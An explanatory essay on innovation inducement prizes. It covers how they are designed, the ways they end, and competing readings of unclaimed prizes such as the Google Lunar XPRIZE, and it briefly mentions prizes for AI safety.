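# Unclaimed innovation prizes and how to read them, from the Longitude rewards to AI safety

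## What an inducement prize is and how one can end

An inducement prize is money that a sponsor promises in advance to whoever reaches a stated goal. The British Parliament offered one in 1714 for a method of finding a ship's longitude at sea, and the New York hotel owner Raymond Orteig offered another in 1919 for the first nonstop flight between New York and Paris. Recognition prizes, such as the Nobel, honour past work instead. In *Innovation inducement prizes*, the economist Heidi Williams makes much the same distinction between "targeted" prizes, where the sponsor specifies the problem beforehand, and "blue-sky" prizes, where nobody specifies it. An inducement prize can go unclaimed, as Orteig's $25,000 did for eight years because nobody had made the flight, whereas a Nobel committee can nearly always find somebody to honour.

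Prizes fell out of favour in the early twentieth century. Challenge Works, a British organisation that designs and runs them, attributes this largely to the patent system and the rise of research grants. Prizes came back in the 1990s, and in 2010 the US Congress gave every federal agency the power to offer them. The US General Services Administration's *Prize and challenge toolkit* (2026) counts nearly 1,300 federal competitions since that year, with more than $250 million on offer. Most are small. The median sum in fiscal 2018 was $80,000, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Prize Competitions*, so the famous multi-million-dollar prizes are few and unrepresentative.

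### Goal, purse, deadline and judge

Every inducement prize has a goal, which sponsors usually set by narrowing a much larger problem. Challenge Works' *A Guide to Challenge Prizes* (2026) gives the example of the Homegrown Innovation Challenge, worth C$33 million. The Canadian foundation behind it worries about food security, specifically about crops that Canada imports out of season. It asks entrants for a market-ready system for growing berries.

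The winning criterion is the written test that an entry must pass, and it is always an imperfect stand-in for what the sponsor wants. In a 2018 paper that Challenge Works summarises, Galasso, Mitchell and Virag modelled a sponsor who can measure only some features of a solution in advance. A team competing for the prize money then has no reason to spend on the others, such as ease of manufacture or how pleasant the product is to use. Letting winners keep their patents partly fixes this, because buyers may then pay for the qualities that the criterion left out.

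The purse is all the money a prize offers, including second places and bonuses. The grand prize is the largest award, for reaching the full goal, and milestone prizes are smaller awards for defined steps on the way. The grand prize can be much smaller than the purse. XPRIZE, an American foundation that runs many of the largest modern prizes, advertised its wildfire competition at $11 million. The track for autonomous firefighting accounted for $5 million of this, and XPRIZE's *Fighting Fire with Innovation* lists the grand prize in that track as $3.5 million. The grand prize should matter much more than the purse to a team deciding whether to enter.

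A prize offer also depends on the sponsor having the money to pay it. The U.S. Code's *Prize competitions*, the statute that governs most federal prizes, bars an agency from announcing a competition until it has the whole cash purse in hand or in written commitments. The agency may raise the purse later, but only if it gives public notice and secures the extra money in the same way.

The deadline is the date on which the offer lapses. Contests to write a better algorithm often run for one to three weeks, according to GSA. Challenge Works says prizes typically take nine months to three years from launch to award, yet it kept its own Longitude Prize on antimicrobial resistance open for almost a decade. The American statute requires an agency to publish the subject, the eligibility rules, the registration process, the prize amount and the basis for choosing a winner, but not a closing date.

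The judge decides whether an entry has met the criterion. Some criteria leave little room for discretion, as with the Ansari X Prize for private spaceflight, which required a single pass-or-fail feat. Others require much more judgment. The panel for the Manchester Prize, a British award for uses of AI, weighed innovation, impact, commercial viability, safety and technical feasibility against one another. In the United States, judges of federal prize competitions may not have a financial interest in an entrant or a family tie to one. A prize can also, in effect, let shoppers judge the entries. When a group of American electric utilities offered $30 million for an efficient refrigerator, Williams recounts, they made most of the money depend on sales.

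Organisers who find a flaw in their rules halfway through a prize cannot respond to an unexpected discovery without changing them. But Challenge Works warns that if the rules keep changing, entrants may conclude that the judging has become subjective and leave.

### First to finish, or best at the deadline

A first-to-finish prize goes to the first entrant who meets a fixed criterion. In a best-at-deadline contest, judges rank the entries received by a fixed date and the sponsor pays the best. Orteig's offer and the Ansari X Prize were both first-to-finish. Best-at-deadline contests are now more common, according to Challenge Works. The berry competition is one of them, with a final deadline in January 2028. The usual advice is to choose first-to-finish for speed and best-at-deadline for quality and novelty, although best-at-deadline contests are more complicated to judge.

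The two designs also differ in how easily they can end without a winner. A pure best-at-deadline contest goes unpaid only if nobody enters, because some entry always ranks first. A first-to-finish prize can also go unpaid because no entry meets the target. The organisers of the antimicrobial prize, which required a test that could tell a bacterial from a viral infection in under an hour, said openly that they did not know whether anyone would ever win it.

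A sponsor can combine the designs by ranking the entries and paying the grand prize only if the best one meets a minimum standard. Such a contest can end with a clear leader and an unpaid grand prize, which is confusing for the public and probably frustrating for the leader.

### Who pays and who carries the risk

The usual case for prizes is that the sponsor pays only for success and can set an ambitious goal without predicting which team or approach will reach it. A grant funder has to choose among proposals for future work, and GSA complains that this pushes agencies towards applicants with a good record and away from disruptive ideas. Economists call grants "push" funding, because they pay for research inputs, and prizes "pull" funding, because they pay for results. Patents are also pull funding.

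A prize can make sense because teams know their own methods and costs better than any funder does. The funder names the goal, and the teams that think they can reach it come forward. In 1983 the economist Brian Wright modelled when this argument holds. According to Challenge Works' summary of the model, prizes work best when problems are hard but not wildly speculative, and when capable researchers are scarce or difficult to identify. For incremental work that will probably succeed, a sponsor should hire someone instead.

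The sponsor pays for design, publicity, testing and judging whether or not anyone wins, so it is not quite true that it "pays only for success". GSA cautions agencies that they often underestimate the effort involved. Sponsors also pay any milestone prizes and seed grants before the contest's outcome is known.

Entrants bear the larger cost, because they must fund their own attempts and most will lose. American law requires registered participants to agree to assume "any and all risks", waive most claims against the government and, unless the agency excuses them, carry insurance or show that they could cover a claim. At a workshop reported in the National Academies' *The Role of Inducement Prizes* (2020), the economist Philip Brookins asked whether the time and materials that losers put into a contest might discourage people from entering the next one, and suggested reimbursing a wider group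 of participants. Because prize money arrives after the work is complete, university scientists in particular may be able to compete only if the project fits research that somebody else already funds, or if they can find an industry partner.

A large prize can be worth much less to each team that enters. If a team has a chance *p* of winning an award *P*, and its attempt will cost *c*, then on cash alone the attempt is worth making only if *p* × *P* is greater than *c*. If five equally good teams compete for $10 million, and there is an even chance that one of them wins before the deadline, each has one chance in ten. The award is then worth $1 million to each team on average, and less than that because the money comes years later. A team whose attempt will cost $3 million needs some other reason to enter, such as publicity, investors or later contracts. Many teams do have such reasons, and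 Challenge Works reports that a seal of quality often motivates them more than the prize money, but they still cannot enter without the savings to pay for an attempt.

Zorina Khan, an economic historian who spoke at the same National Academies workshop, was sceptical for other reasons. Administrators and panels decide what is worth rewarding with a prize, and her research suggests that such systems lack transparency and have no process for correcting errors. She thought prizes were most useful for work that markets do not drive. Challenge Works, whose business is running prizes, also concedes that there is little robust evidence on their effects.

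Inducement prizes have lately attracted attention in AI safety too. Delaney, in *AI safety prizes*, argues that they may suit the new AI philanthropists, whose investments could grow considerably before a payment is due and who might later have advanced AI systems to help with the judging. AI alignment would be the hardest problem to write a criterion for. The British government's AI Security Institute describes it as the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend, without damaging side effects and with humans still able to supervise and control them. Delaney doubts that anyone can yet specify a solution in enough technical detail.

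### Six endings

In the simplest case, a prize is *paid as written*: somebody meets the original criterion by the original deadline, and the sponsor pays the grand prize on the announced terms. A prize is *paid after renewal or extension* if somebody wins it only after the sponsor has reopened the offer or moved the deadline.

A prize is *partly paid* if the sponsor gives out some of the money at the final judging and keeps the rest, typically because the best entries fell short of the full goal. Milestone prizes do not count. A prize is *paid in dispute* if the claimant receives money while still disagreeing with the judges about whether the entry met the criterion or how much it earned.

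That leaves two endings in which nobody receives a final award. A prize is *cancelled* if the sponsor withdraws the offer while it is still open, and *expired* if the time runs out before anyone meets the criterion.

A prize is unclaimed if the sponsor had not paid the grand prize by the deadline or closure, even if it paid smaller awards. All expired and cancelled prizes are unclaimed, and so is a partly paid prize if the grand prize was withheld. The term describes a prize at a particular date, and the prize may still be won later. Orteig's first five-year offer expired unclaimed in 1924, and Charles Lindbergh won the renewed offer three years later.

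| Prize | Offered | Purse | Goal | Ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longitude rewards | 1714 | Up to £20,000 | Find a ship's longitude at sea | Paid in dispute |
| Orteig Prize | 1919 | $25,000 | Fly nonstop between New York and Paris | Paid after renewal, 1927 |
| Super Efficient Refrigerator Program | 1992 | $30m | Build an efficient refrigerator and sell 250,000 by 1997 | Expired |
| Rockefeller Foundation diagnostic prize | 1994 | $1m | Make a cheap, rapid test for gonorrhoea and chlamydia | Expired |
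| Ansari X Prize | 1996 | $10m | Fly a private craft built for three people to 100 km, twice in two weeks | Paid as written, 2004 |
| DARPA Grand Challenge | 2004 | $1m, then $2m | Send a driverless vehicle across a desert course | Paid after renewal, 2005 |
| Archon X Prize | 2006 | $10m | Sequence 100 human genomes in 10 days for under $10,000 each | Cancelled, 2013 |
| Google Lunar XPRIZE | 2007 | $30m | Land a private craft on the Moon, travel 500 metres and send back video | Expired, 2018 |
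| Tricorder XPRIZE | 2012 | $10m | Build a portable device that diagnoses a set of common conditions | Partly paid, 2017 |
| Longitude Prize on antimicrobial resistance | 2014 | £8m grand prize, plus seed grants | Tell bacterial from viral infection in under an hour | Paid in 2024, after almost a decade |
| Inverse Scaling Prize | 2022 | $250,000 | Find tasks that larger language models do worse than smaller ones | Partly paid, 2023 |
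| XPRIZE Wildfire | 2023 | $11m | In one track, find and put out a fire within 1,000 square km in 10 minutes | Partly paid: $4.55m, announced by XPRIZE (2026) |

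## Four readings of a prize that nobody wins

On 23 January 2018 Peter Diamandis, the founder of XPRIZE, and Marcus Shingles, its chief executive, announced that nobody would win the $20 million grand prize for landing a private craft on the Moon. They gave several explanations in a statement that GeekWire printed in full. They said that teams had struggled to raise money and satisfy regulators, but that the competition had still helped to start a commercial space industry, which was its "ultimate goal". They added that if all of XPRIZE's competitions had winners, the foundation would not be "audacious enough".

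An unclaimed prize has three common readings: the sponsor made a bad offer, the sponsor lost little, or the failure is informative. A fourth comes from critics rather than organisers, who think that prizes are a weak instrument and that people misremember the famous successes. More than one reading can be true of the same prize, and Diamandis evidently believes several. But they lead to different next steps, so a sponsor with an unpaid grand prize can't act on all of them.

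### The sponsor made a bad offer

On this view, the goal may have been reachable, but the sponsor set the wrong sum, deadline or criterion. Prize organisers are surprisingly willing to admit this. Chanda Gonzales-Mowrer, the senior director of the lunar prize, conceded in MIT Technology Review's *Why getting back to the moon is so damn hard* (2018) that in 2007 the organisers had assumed launch contracts would cost less than they did. The teams together eventually raised more than $300 million to compete for a $20 million award.

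*The X Prize* (2012), a profile of Diamandis and his foundation, sets out his rules for designing a good prize. The award should typically be $10 million or more. The goal should be clear, measurable and reachable in three to eight years, because people lose interest in anything slower. The competition should describe a problem and leave the solution open, and there should be a market waiting for whatever wins. Readers can also use these rules to look for mistakes afterwards. The lunar prize, for example, started with a five-year deadline, well within his range, but ran for more than ten years.

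A fixed prize criterion can look nearly impossible at launch and be obsolete before anyone wins, as happened with XPRIZE's genomics prize. When the foundation announced it in 2006, Chad Nusbaum of the Broad Institute, a genetics research centre, said in Perkel's *Who wants the X Prize?* that the goal was "far beyond what anyone has done at any price", and some of the obvious candidates did not plan to enter. By 2013 the industry had made sequencing so cheap that the prize no longer had a purpose. Diamandis cancelled it, writing in HuffPost's *Outpaced by Innovation* that it was "not incentivizing the technological changes" the organisers wanted.

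Entrants' decisions can also show that an offer is bad, even when the entrants don't complain. FireSwarm Solutions, a Canadian drone company, reached the finals of XPRIZE's wildfire competition and then withdrew. Its co-founder Melanie Bitner told Mouallem, in *How to win an XPRIZE*, that the company had raised its first investment and wanted to start working with customers sooner. It had a chance at a $3.5 million grand prize but decided that its time was better spent elsewhere. Another team, Wildfire Quest, could not get the American aviation regulator to approve the capsule it had built to drop fire suppressant. It improvised with vacuum-sealed bags, then withdrew hours before its test for reasons that XPRIZE would not disclose. Changing the purse would not have solved the capsule problem, but an organiser could have settled what the regulator would allow before asking teams to build anything.

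On this reading, the sponsor should redesign the prize and offer it again, with more money, more time or a better test. This doesn't always work. Drug Discovery News' *X Prize Foundation nixes genetics-oriented prize* recounts that XPRIZE rewrote the goal of its genomics prize, asking for the genomes of 100 people aged 100 or over, within 30 days instead of 10, at $1,000 or less each instead of $10,000. Only two teams signed up. Although it had already changed the goal once, XPRIZE now says it cancelled the competition "rather than shift the goalposts".

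Anyone can blame an unclaimed prize on a bad offer, because nearly every goal becomes reachable with enough money and time. This diagnosis is useful only if a realistic change to the offer would have altered the result. Good evidence would be a capable team that stopped because it lacked a particular sum, or one that met the criterion a few months after the deadline.

### The sponsor lost little

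Google paid the lunar teams more than $6 million for reaching milestones and kept the rest of its $30 million. Diamandis and Shingles said Google got a lot in return. By their account, the teams and their parent companies had raised over $300 million, including one investment of $90 million. They had created hundreds of jobs and founded the first commercial space companies in India, Malaysia, Israel and Hungary. One team had obtained the first American approval for a private payload to leave Earth's orbit. XPRIZE later put the teams' investment at more than $420 million and concluded that "winning an XPRIZE is not necessary for success".

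Prize organisers like to measure this kind of return as leverage, entrants' total spending divided by the purse. *X PRIZE Foundation*, a Stanford business case (Hoyt and Phills, 2007), reports that 26 teams spent over $100 million pursuing the $10 million Ansari X Prize, a leverage of more than ten. Scientific American's *Are XPRIZEs the Future of Scientific Discovery and Exploration?* reports $400,000 of spending on the $25,000 Orteig Prize, a leverage of about sixteen. Nobody won the lunar contest, but if the whole $420 million counts as spending on it, its leverage was fourteen, similar to the other two.

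A prize that somebody wins can also disappoint. In 2010 XPRIZE paid its $10 million automotive prize for cars that could travel 100 miles on a gallon of petrol or the energy equivalent. The organisers hoped a large manufacturer would buy some of the technology, but Scientific American reports that none did. The earlier Ansari X Prize went much better, because Richard Branson built Virgin Galactic around the winning design. If a sponsor's aim is to start an industry, whether it pays the grand prize may be secondary.

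It is harder to know how much of the lunar activity to credit to the prize. The $300 million includes government contracts and venture capital raised by companies that had other plans for the Moon. Moon Express wanted to mine it, and Astrobotic wanted to deliver cargo to it. MIT Technology Review says the competitors were never "in it for the trophy", which explains why many of them carried on after the prize ended, but also suggests that some would have started without it. The prize should be credited only with its counterfactual effect, meaning what would not have happened without it. Diamandis and Shingles gave totals but did not estimate what the same companies would have raised anyway.

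Leverage is also an odd thing to maximise. A sponsor that cared only about leverage would want teams to spend heavily and then fail, because it would get their spending without paying the grand prize. Teams would presumably notice if this kept happening.

Somebody who thinks that little was lost will want to repeat the prize or keep it going. Diamandis and Shingles suggested either finding a new sponsor to replace Google's money or continuing without any. XPRIZE later revived the competition as a non-cash award. If teams will compete as hard for that, it is unclear what the $30 million added.

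### The failure is informative

Diamandis has repeated his point about audacity for years. In LEADERS's *Peter Diamandis XPRIZE Foundation*, he reasons that a foundation's goals are too easy if teams win all of its prizes and too hard if they win none. He wants "the intersection of audacity and achievability". An occasional unclaimed prize is therefore a sign that the foundation is choosing its goals well.

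This argument concerns a whole series of prizes. Many people also conclude that if good teams try to solve a particular problem and fail, nobody can currently solve it. Mouallem makes this case for the wildfire competition, whose grand prize went unpaid in September 2026. Teams in the firefighting track had ten minutes to find and put out a fire in the Alaskan wilderness, while ignoring decoys such as a lit barbecue. Anduril, a large American defence company, missed its first two test fires. Mouallem thought the difficulties might show that XPRIZE "had selected a problem worthy of one".

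The trial showed more than that nobody had met the criterion, which alone would not have revealed whether detection or suppression was the obstacle. After Anduril's second miss, the judges offered to let it skip detection and demonstrate only the drones that drop suppressant. An observer could therefore see that detection had stopped the system before it could try to fight a fire.

The organisers and funders described the result in similar terms. MyRadar (2026), one of the companies that received an award, reproduced the announcement, in which the programme's director, Andrea Santy, credited the teams with "helping identify where continued innovation is needed". Genny Biggs of the Gordon and Betty Moore Foundation, a co-sponsor, spoke of technical gaps in detecting fires from space. Neither named the gaps. Both had good reason to find something positive to say about an unpaid grand prize,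 so I'd want to see the test data before giving their statements much weight.

We can learn what current technology can do only from teams that made a real attempt. Three teams were left in the Alaskan finals, and one of them, Dryad Networks, had to postpone its trial because essential equipment had not arrived. Neither that delay nor FireSwarm's decision to look for customers is evidence about how well current technology can deal with wildfires.

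The genomics prize is a stronger warning. The industry was approaching cheap, fast sequencing without the prize, but an outsider who knew only that $10 million had sat unclaimed for seven years might have concluded that such sequencing was out of reach.

Diamandis told LEADERS that, across its prizes, XPRIZE had found a winner "all but two times". He doesn't give a target failure rate, so it's hard to say whether two failures suggest audacity or caution. The count is also generous, because XPRIZE lists a grand prize winner for its Tricorder competition even though it withheld part of the money.

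A sponsor who takes this view should rethink the problem before offering more money for it. The useful next step is to find out where the best teams got stuck and pay for work on those obstacles, perhaps through a grant or a smaller prize. In a related effort on wildfires, XPRIZE has planned a further phase of 12 to 15 months to help teams turn the promising parts of their systems into products that fire services can use.

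### Prizes are a weak instrument

The economic historian Zorina Khan thinks the case for prizes depends on stories that are partly false. The most popular is about the longitude reward. *The X Prize* tells the usual version, in which an English carpenter won £20,000 for the invention behind the marine chronometer. In *Inventing Prizes*, Khan (2015) objects that nobody officially won the reward. Spain, Venice and Holland had also offered large sums for a way to find longitude and eventually given up, but prize enthusiasts rarely mention those offers.

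Her other examples follow a similar pattern. Napoleon III offered a prize for a cheap substitute for butter, and Hippolyte Mège-Mouriès won it with margarine. But inventors in many countries were already looking for a substitute, and Mège-Mouriès also took out patents. The people who bought his Dutch and American rights then improved margarine until they could sell it. It isn't obvious how much of this to credit to the prize.

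In 1863 a firm of billiard table makers offered $10,000 for a replacement for ivory. John Wesley Hyatt patented one and grew rich from it, but the firm never paid the prize. In 2015 Khan thought Hyatt might have chosen not to take the money. In a podcast interview, *The Role of Prizes in Innovation* (Khan 2021), she said without qualification that he had turned it down because his invention was worth much more. If she is right, a prize can go unclaimed even when someone has solved the problem, because the solution is worth more than the prize.

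Hyatt's case leads to Khan's main economic argument. London's Royal Society of Arts, which began offering prizes in the 1750s, did not let winners patent their inventions. Inventors with valuable ideas therefore took out patents instead, and the society attracted what Khan calls "lemons", inventions worth less on the market than the prize. A modern sponsor can avoid this by letting winners keep their patents, but then it may be paying people the market would have rewarded anyway. Either way, the sponsor has to guess what an invention is worth before it exists. If the prize is too small, nobody enters, and if it is too large, it draws people away from better work. Khan imagines a $200 million mousetrap prize tempting cancer researchers to change fields.

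*Prizes Have Not Worked Well*, a post on the economist Arnold Kling's website, adds that taxpayers bear the loss if a government pays a prize for a better wind turbine that nobody buys, whereas under a patent the inventor bears it.

Khan disputes the claim that an unclaimed prize costs the sponsor little. The Bréant award, a French fund, offered 100,000 francs for a way to cure cholera or prevent epidemics, and most of the money was still there well into the twentieth century. She counts this as "money left on the table", because it could have funded more promising work. The same objection applies to American agencies today, because they must secure all the prize money before they announce a prize.

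She also worries about credibility. The French Academy of Sciences offered a prize in 1775 for making soda from common salt. Nicolas Leblanc found a workable process but never received the money. Inventors who hear of such a case will reasonably trust the next offer less. This is a serious problem when a sponsor refuses to pay for a real solution, but it hardly applies to the lunar prize, because no team attempted a launch before the deadline.

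Khan and Diamandis disagree most directly about the money that entrants spend. Khan finds that entrants' investment exceeds the award in almost all competitions. Organisers celebrate this as leverage, but she considers it a misallocation of resources. In her telling, Google got ten years of publicity and information from the lunar teams and then cancelled the award. "Cancelled" is a little unfair, since Google had agreed to several extensions before declining another. But she is right that the teams bore most of the cost, which a sponsor's accounts will leave out.

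*The High-Dollar Prize Finds its Limit*, a commentary on the lunar result, comes close to Khan's position. It suggests that some challenges are "not suited to scrappy contests and oversized checks", and points out that the Apollo programme drew on hundreds of thousands of people from more than 20,000 companies and universities. But it ends by proposing that private spaceflight "just takes a lot more money", a problem that a sponsor could address with a bigger prize.

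Khan thinks governments should never use prizes and should fund innovation another way. When Elon Musk offered $100 million through XPRIZE for removing carbon from the air, she argued for putting a price on emissions instead, preferably by auctioning carbon rights that firms could trade. Conversable Economist's *The Problems with Prizes as Innovation Policy* (2016), which summarises her work, describes how the old prize societies themselves largely gave up prizes and began lobbying for patents, research grants and the spread of technical information.

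In her milder 2015 article, she allows that prizes may help where markets fail, as with vaccines and tropical medicines, because an inventor can capture so little of the benefit to society. This is a large exception, since XPRIZE claims to work exactly where markets fail, though one may doubt that fuel-efficient cars qualify. Much of her historical evidence also concerns committees and exhibition juries with wide discretion, who rewarded things like neatness and an entrant's struggle against adversity. That is a good reason to distrust panels, but a weaker objection to a prize for landing on the Moon, where the judges have much less to decide.

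### Where the readings part

The plainest disagreement is about what it means when an attempt costs more than the prize pays. Suppose an attempt costs ten times the grand prize. Gonzales-Mowrer's remark about launch contracts suggests an error in the budget. Diamandis thinks prizes are supposed to work this way, because teams will raise the rest from people who want the resulting business. Khan regards the extra spending as a cost to society. To decide between them, we need to know whether capable teams stopped because they ran out of money, and what their investors would otherwise have funded.

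*Time allowed* matters because any deadline is partly arbitrary. Diamandis (2009) recommends three to eight years, but lists among its successes the first Kremer Prize for human-powered flight, which was offered in 1959 and won in 1977. A sponsor who had closed it after eight years might have concluded that the problem was too hard. The deadline was probably the mistake if a team reaches the goal shortly after a prize expires, whereas decades without success mean the goal was far away.

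*Clarity of the rules* depends on whether a team could tell in advance what would count as winning. The automotive prize had a 137-page rulebook, which Diamandis defends as necessary and Ron Mathis, the winning team's chief designer, praised. Khan doubts that administrators can write down what makes an invention valuable at all. When teams fail a test, the result is some evidence about the problem if the test was clear and relevant, but it mostly reflects on the sponsor if the test was vague or irrelevant.

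In disputes about *after-effects*, the claim that little was lost depends almost entirely on what the teams went on to do and whether they would have done it without the prize. XPRIZE's totals cover only what the teams did. Khan's examples of inventors who were already at work are a reason to ask whether the prize made a difference.

The hardest disagreement is over *how much failure shows about a problem's difficulty*. This depends on how much serious effort the prize drew, meaning work by entrants with a real chance of meeting the criterion, rather than on how many entrants registered. Anduril flew a fleet of aircraft over Alaska and missed two fires, so its failure is some evidence that finding fires is hard. In 1777 the Royal Society of Arts offered a gold medal for a way to measure the sweetness of sugary substances. According to Khan, nobody tried, so nobody learned from the unclaimed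 medal how hard the task was.

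## Purse and cost in the Google Lunar and Ansari prizes

XPRIZE has organised two races for private spacecraft. In 2004 a team won the $10 million Ansari X Prize for a short trip to the edge of space. In 2018 the $20 million Google Lunar grand prize for landing on the Moon expired unclaimed. Both were first-to-finish prizes, and in both races a team could expect to spend more than it would win. The craft that won the Ansari prize cost well over $10 million, so the fact that going to the Moon costs more than $20 million doesn't fully explain why nobody won the lunar prize.

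### The offer to go to the Moon

XPRIZE and Google announced the lunar prize on 13 September 2007. A team had to land a craft on the Moon, move at least 500 metres across the surface and send back photographs and video. The first team to succeed would get $20 million, falling to $15 million after the end of 2012 and to nothing after the end of 2014. The second would get $5 million. The remaining $5 million of the purse was for bonuses, such as for finding ice, surviving the two-week lunar night or promoting diversity.

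At least 90% of each team's funding had to come from private sources, but XPRIZE arranged some help with costs. SpaceX promised launches at cost, about 10% below its list price, and the SETI Institute offered to handle communications from the lunar surface for free.

The Space Review's *Google's moonshot* compared the purse with likely costs four days after the announcement. A launch on SpaceX's Falcon 1 rocket would cost $6–7 million even with the discount. Sojourner, a much simpler rover that NASA had sent to Mars in the 1990s, had cost about $25 million to develop. Together, these came to more than the whole $30 million purse, and no single team could win all of that because the second prize had to go to a different team.

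Teams would therefore need sponsors or customers, and it was unclear who these would be. Several companies had already tried to make a business out of private lunar landers and rovers, but all had faded away or gone dormant, including one that Diamandis had led. He told The Space Review that XPRIZE had also considered a prize for carrying people into orbit, but "Google got really excited about the Moon". Choosing a goal that excites a sponsor is a good way to fund a prize, but it doesn't show that entrants will find customers for later flights.

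### Ten years of changing rules

| Announced | Deadline | Other changes |
|---|---|---|
| September 2007 | End of 2012 for $20m, end of 2014 for $15m | |
| 2009 or 2010 | End of 2015 | First prize stays at $20m, but falls to $15m if a government craft lands first |
| November 2013 | End of 2015 | XPRIZE drops the government rule and adds up to $6m for milestones on Earth |
| December 2014 | End of 2016 | Applies only if a team documents a scheduled launch by the end of 2015 |
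| 2015 | End of 2017 | Applies only if a team has a launch contract by the end of 2015; the others have until the end of 2016 |
| August 2017 | 31 March 2018 | Teams must finish the mission by this date; XPRIZE adds $4.75m for milestones in space |

Accounts of the first extension disagree on its date and length. IEEE Spectrum's *The XPrize's Lunar Deadline Looms* describes a three-year extension in 2009, while others date it to 2010. Xconomy's *In Google's Moon Race, Teams Face a Reckoning* (2012) describes a one-year extension, granted as a concession to the financial crisis. Both lengths are partly right, because the deadline for winning the full $20 million moved back three years, but the date when the whole offer lapsed moved back only one.

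The Google Lunar prize included a penalty, triggered by a government landing on the Moon, that was supposed to hurry the teams. XPRIZE removed it weeks before China's Chang'e-3 lander would have triggered it. *As China goes to the Moon, prize teams stay in the race*, in The Space Review, quotes Alex Hall, then the prize's senior director, as writing that the penalty "no longer served any useful purpose". It's hard to see how the penalty could have hurried the teams if the organisers were going to withdraw it when it was about to apply. Its removal also gave the teams some reason to expect that later deadlines would move.

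The last deadline change gave teams less extra time than the dates suggest. Until August 2017, they had to launch by 31 December, according to 9to5Google. The new rule required them to complete the mission by 31 March. SpaceIL, the Israeli team, expected its journey to take weeks, so it gained rather less than three months.

XPRIZE also had to decide what counted as a launch contract, because the contest now depended on at least one team having one. Chanda Gonzales-Mowrer, who succeeded Hall, said her staff spent four to five months checking SpaceIL's. According to The Space Review's *Still chasing the Moon*, they checked that the rocket could send the lander to the Moon and that the team had made its initial down payments, but did not require proof that the team could afford the rest. In January 2017 XPRIZE announced that five teams had verified contracts. By April, The Jewish Press (2017)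 was reporting that SpaceIL's own launch broker did not expect it to be ready that year.

### What the milestone prizes paid

Published figures for the money that teams received during the Google Lunar XPRIZE range from $5.25 million to more than $6 million. In 2013 XPRIZE offered up to $6 million for tests on Earth: three awards of $1 million for landing systems, four of $500,000 for mobility and four of $250,000 for cameras. Not all of these were won, and five teams shared $5.25 million in January 2015, according to XPRIZE (2017). MIT Technology Review uses the same figure.

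Two years later XPRIZE split the separate $1 million diversity prize equally among 16 teams, as Via Satellite's *Google Lunar XPRIZE Winners Announced* (2017) reports. This brings the total paid to $6.25 million, which fits the "more than $6 million" in XPRIZE's closing statement. Only $5.25 million of that rewarded technical progress, and the other $1 million rewarded educational outreach. Physics Today's *The demise of the Google Lunar X Prize* (2018) puts the milestone prizes alone at $6 million, which is probably the amount offered rather than the amount paid.

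These awards were also less generous than they look, because XPRIZE would have deducted them from any first or second prize a team won. To a team that expected to win, they were an advance on its winnings. An advance still helps a company that is short of cash, but Astrobotic, an American company that won more milestone money than any other team, received $1.75 million, under 3% of the cost of a $60 million mission. It left the contest at the end of 2016, according to Air & Space's *And the Google Lunar XPRIZE Goes to… No One*.

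In 2017, XPRIZE offered milestone prizes of $1.75 million for reaching the Moon and $3 million for a soft landing, to be shared if several teams succeeded. These were less useful than the earlier milestone prizes to a team that needed cash, because it had to build and launch its craft before it could earn either.

### When it makes sense to enter

The cash test of whether to enter, *p* × *P* > *c*, leaves out whatever else a team gains from the attempt. With these other benefits as *B*, the condition becomes:

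*p* × *P* + *B* > *c*

As before, *p* is the chance of winning, *P* the prize and *c* the cost. *B* can include payments from customers, sponsorship, publicity, or the satisfaction of a donor who wants to see a spacecraft on the Moon.

*The Google Lunar X PRIZE at five* (The Space Review, 2012) put the cost of a mission at $60–100 million. A team certain to win the $20 million prize (*p* = 1) would still have to find $40–80 million elsewhere. For a team with a one-in-five chance of winning, the prize is worth $4 million on average, so *B* has to be $56–96 million.

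If *B* were zero, a team certain to win would need a prize of $60–100 million, and a team with one chance in ten would need $600 million to $1 billion. No sponsor is going to offer that much for a small rover. The organisers were relying on *B* from the start, whether or not they thought of it this way.

Individual teams' budgets show a similar gap between cost and purse. Xconomy reports that Moon Express, an American company, expected its first mission to cost just under $60 million. It could have won at most $25 million, including every bonus. A team at Penn State University also estimated its costs at $60 million. Its leader said the university valued its new space research centre far more than the prize, so *B* accounted for most of its incentive to compete.

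The formula leaves out a second condition: a team must raise the money for its flight before it can win the prize. Xconomy put the price of a place on a rocket at $10–60 million, and teams had to book two to three years ahead and pay much of the fee up front. So a team could have an excellent chance of winning, and enough future customers to make the mission worthwhile, and still fail to launch because nobody would lend it the money.

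Hall surveyed the teams about their funding in 2012. Of the 26 then in the contest, 12 had raised less than a quarter of what they thought they needed. Nine said they would consider merging or dropping out if they couldn't raise substantial funds that year. Hall said the shortfall among the 12 did not concern her because several teams were "very confident" of finding the money, but she acknowledged that a cynic might call the competition a fundraising contest.

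She probably should have been concerned. Nature's *Moon shots stuck on Earth* (2014) found that none of the 18 teams remaining two years later had reported raising enough money. The survey also measured progress against the teams' own budgets, some of which were much too low. SpaceIL first expected to need about $8 million, according to Wall's *Holiday Miracle?*, but ended up needing $85 million.

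### Why the five finalists did not fly

SpaceIL was short of both money and time. The nonprofit, which wanted to inspire Israeli children to study science, relied on donors. In October 2015 it had raised $40 million and thought it needed another $10 million. By November 2017 it had raised $55 million and needed another $30 million. Eran Privman, its chief executive, told SpaceNews that the team would finish assembling the lander in January and then test it for some months. It could skip the tests and launch by the end of March, he said, "but it wouldn't be professional". He asked for three to six more months.

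Such cost growth is common in spaceflight. Scott Hubbard, a former director of NASA's Ames Research Center, told Physics Today that missions are "planned by optimists but executed by pessimists". A team may include a shortcut in its first budget because it seems sensible, then decide it is reckless because one fault could destroy the mission, and spend more to do the work properly.

**TeamIndus**, from India, had raised about half of the $60–65 million it needed, according to The Hindu. It was paying for its rocket in instalments and was rumoured to have made only the first payment. Its hardware was due for checks about six months before launch but was far from ready. A launch failure in August 2017 had also grounded the rocket until at least January 2018. TeamIndus and its launch provider ended their contract by mutual agreement that month. In a statement printed by SpaceNews, the team said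 it had already told the organisers that it would miss the deadline.

Hakuto, a Japanese team, built a 4-kilogram rover but no lander, and paid TeamIndus to carry the rover on its lander. Physics Today's *Google Lunar X Prize hopefuls struggle to lift off* (2018) reports that Hakuto had raised the roughly $10 million it needed, finished its tests and shipped the rover to India. Its leader, Takeshi Hakamada, had said of the contest that "the difficulty is not in the technology" but in the fundraising. Hakuto lost its ride because TeamIndus could not raise enough money.

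Moon Express said that a $20 million funding round in 2017 would pay to finish and launch its lander, SpaceNews reports. It was also the only finalist that had publicly obtained its government's permission to send a payload to the Moon. But it had booked the Electron, a new rocket that had not reached orbit by the start of 2018, and it never announced a launch date. The Electron was attractive because it cost less than $5 million a launch, but it was so small that Moon Express had redesigned its lander to fit.

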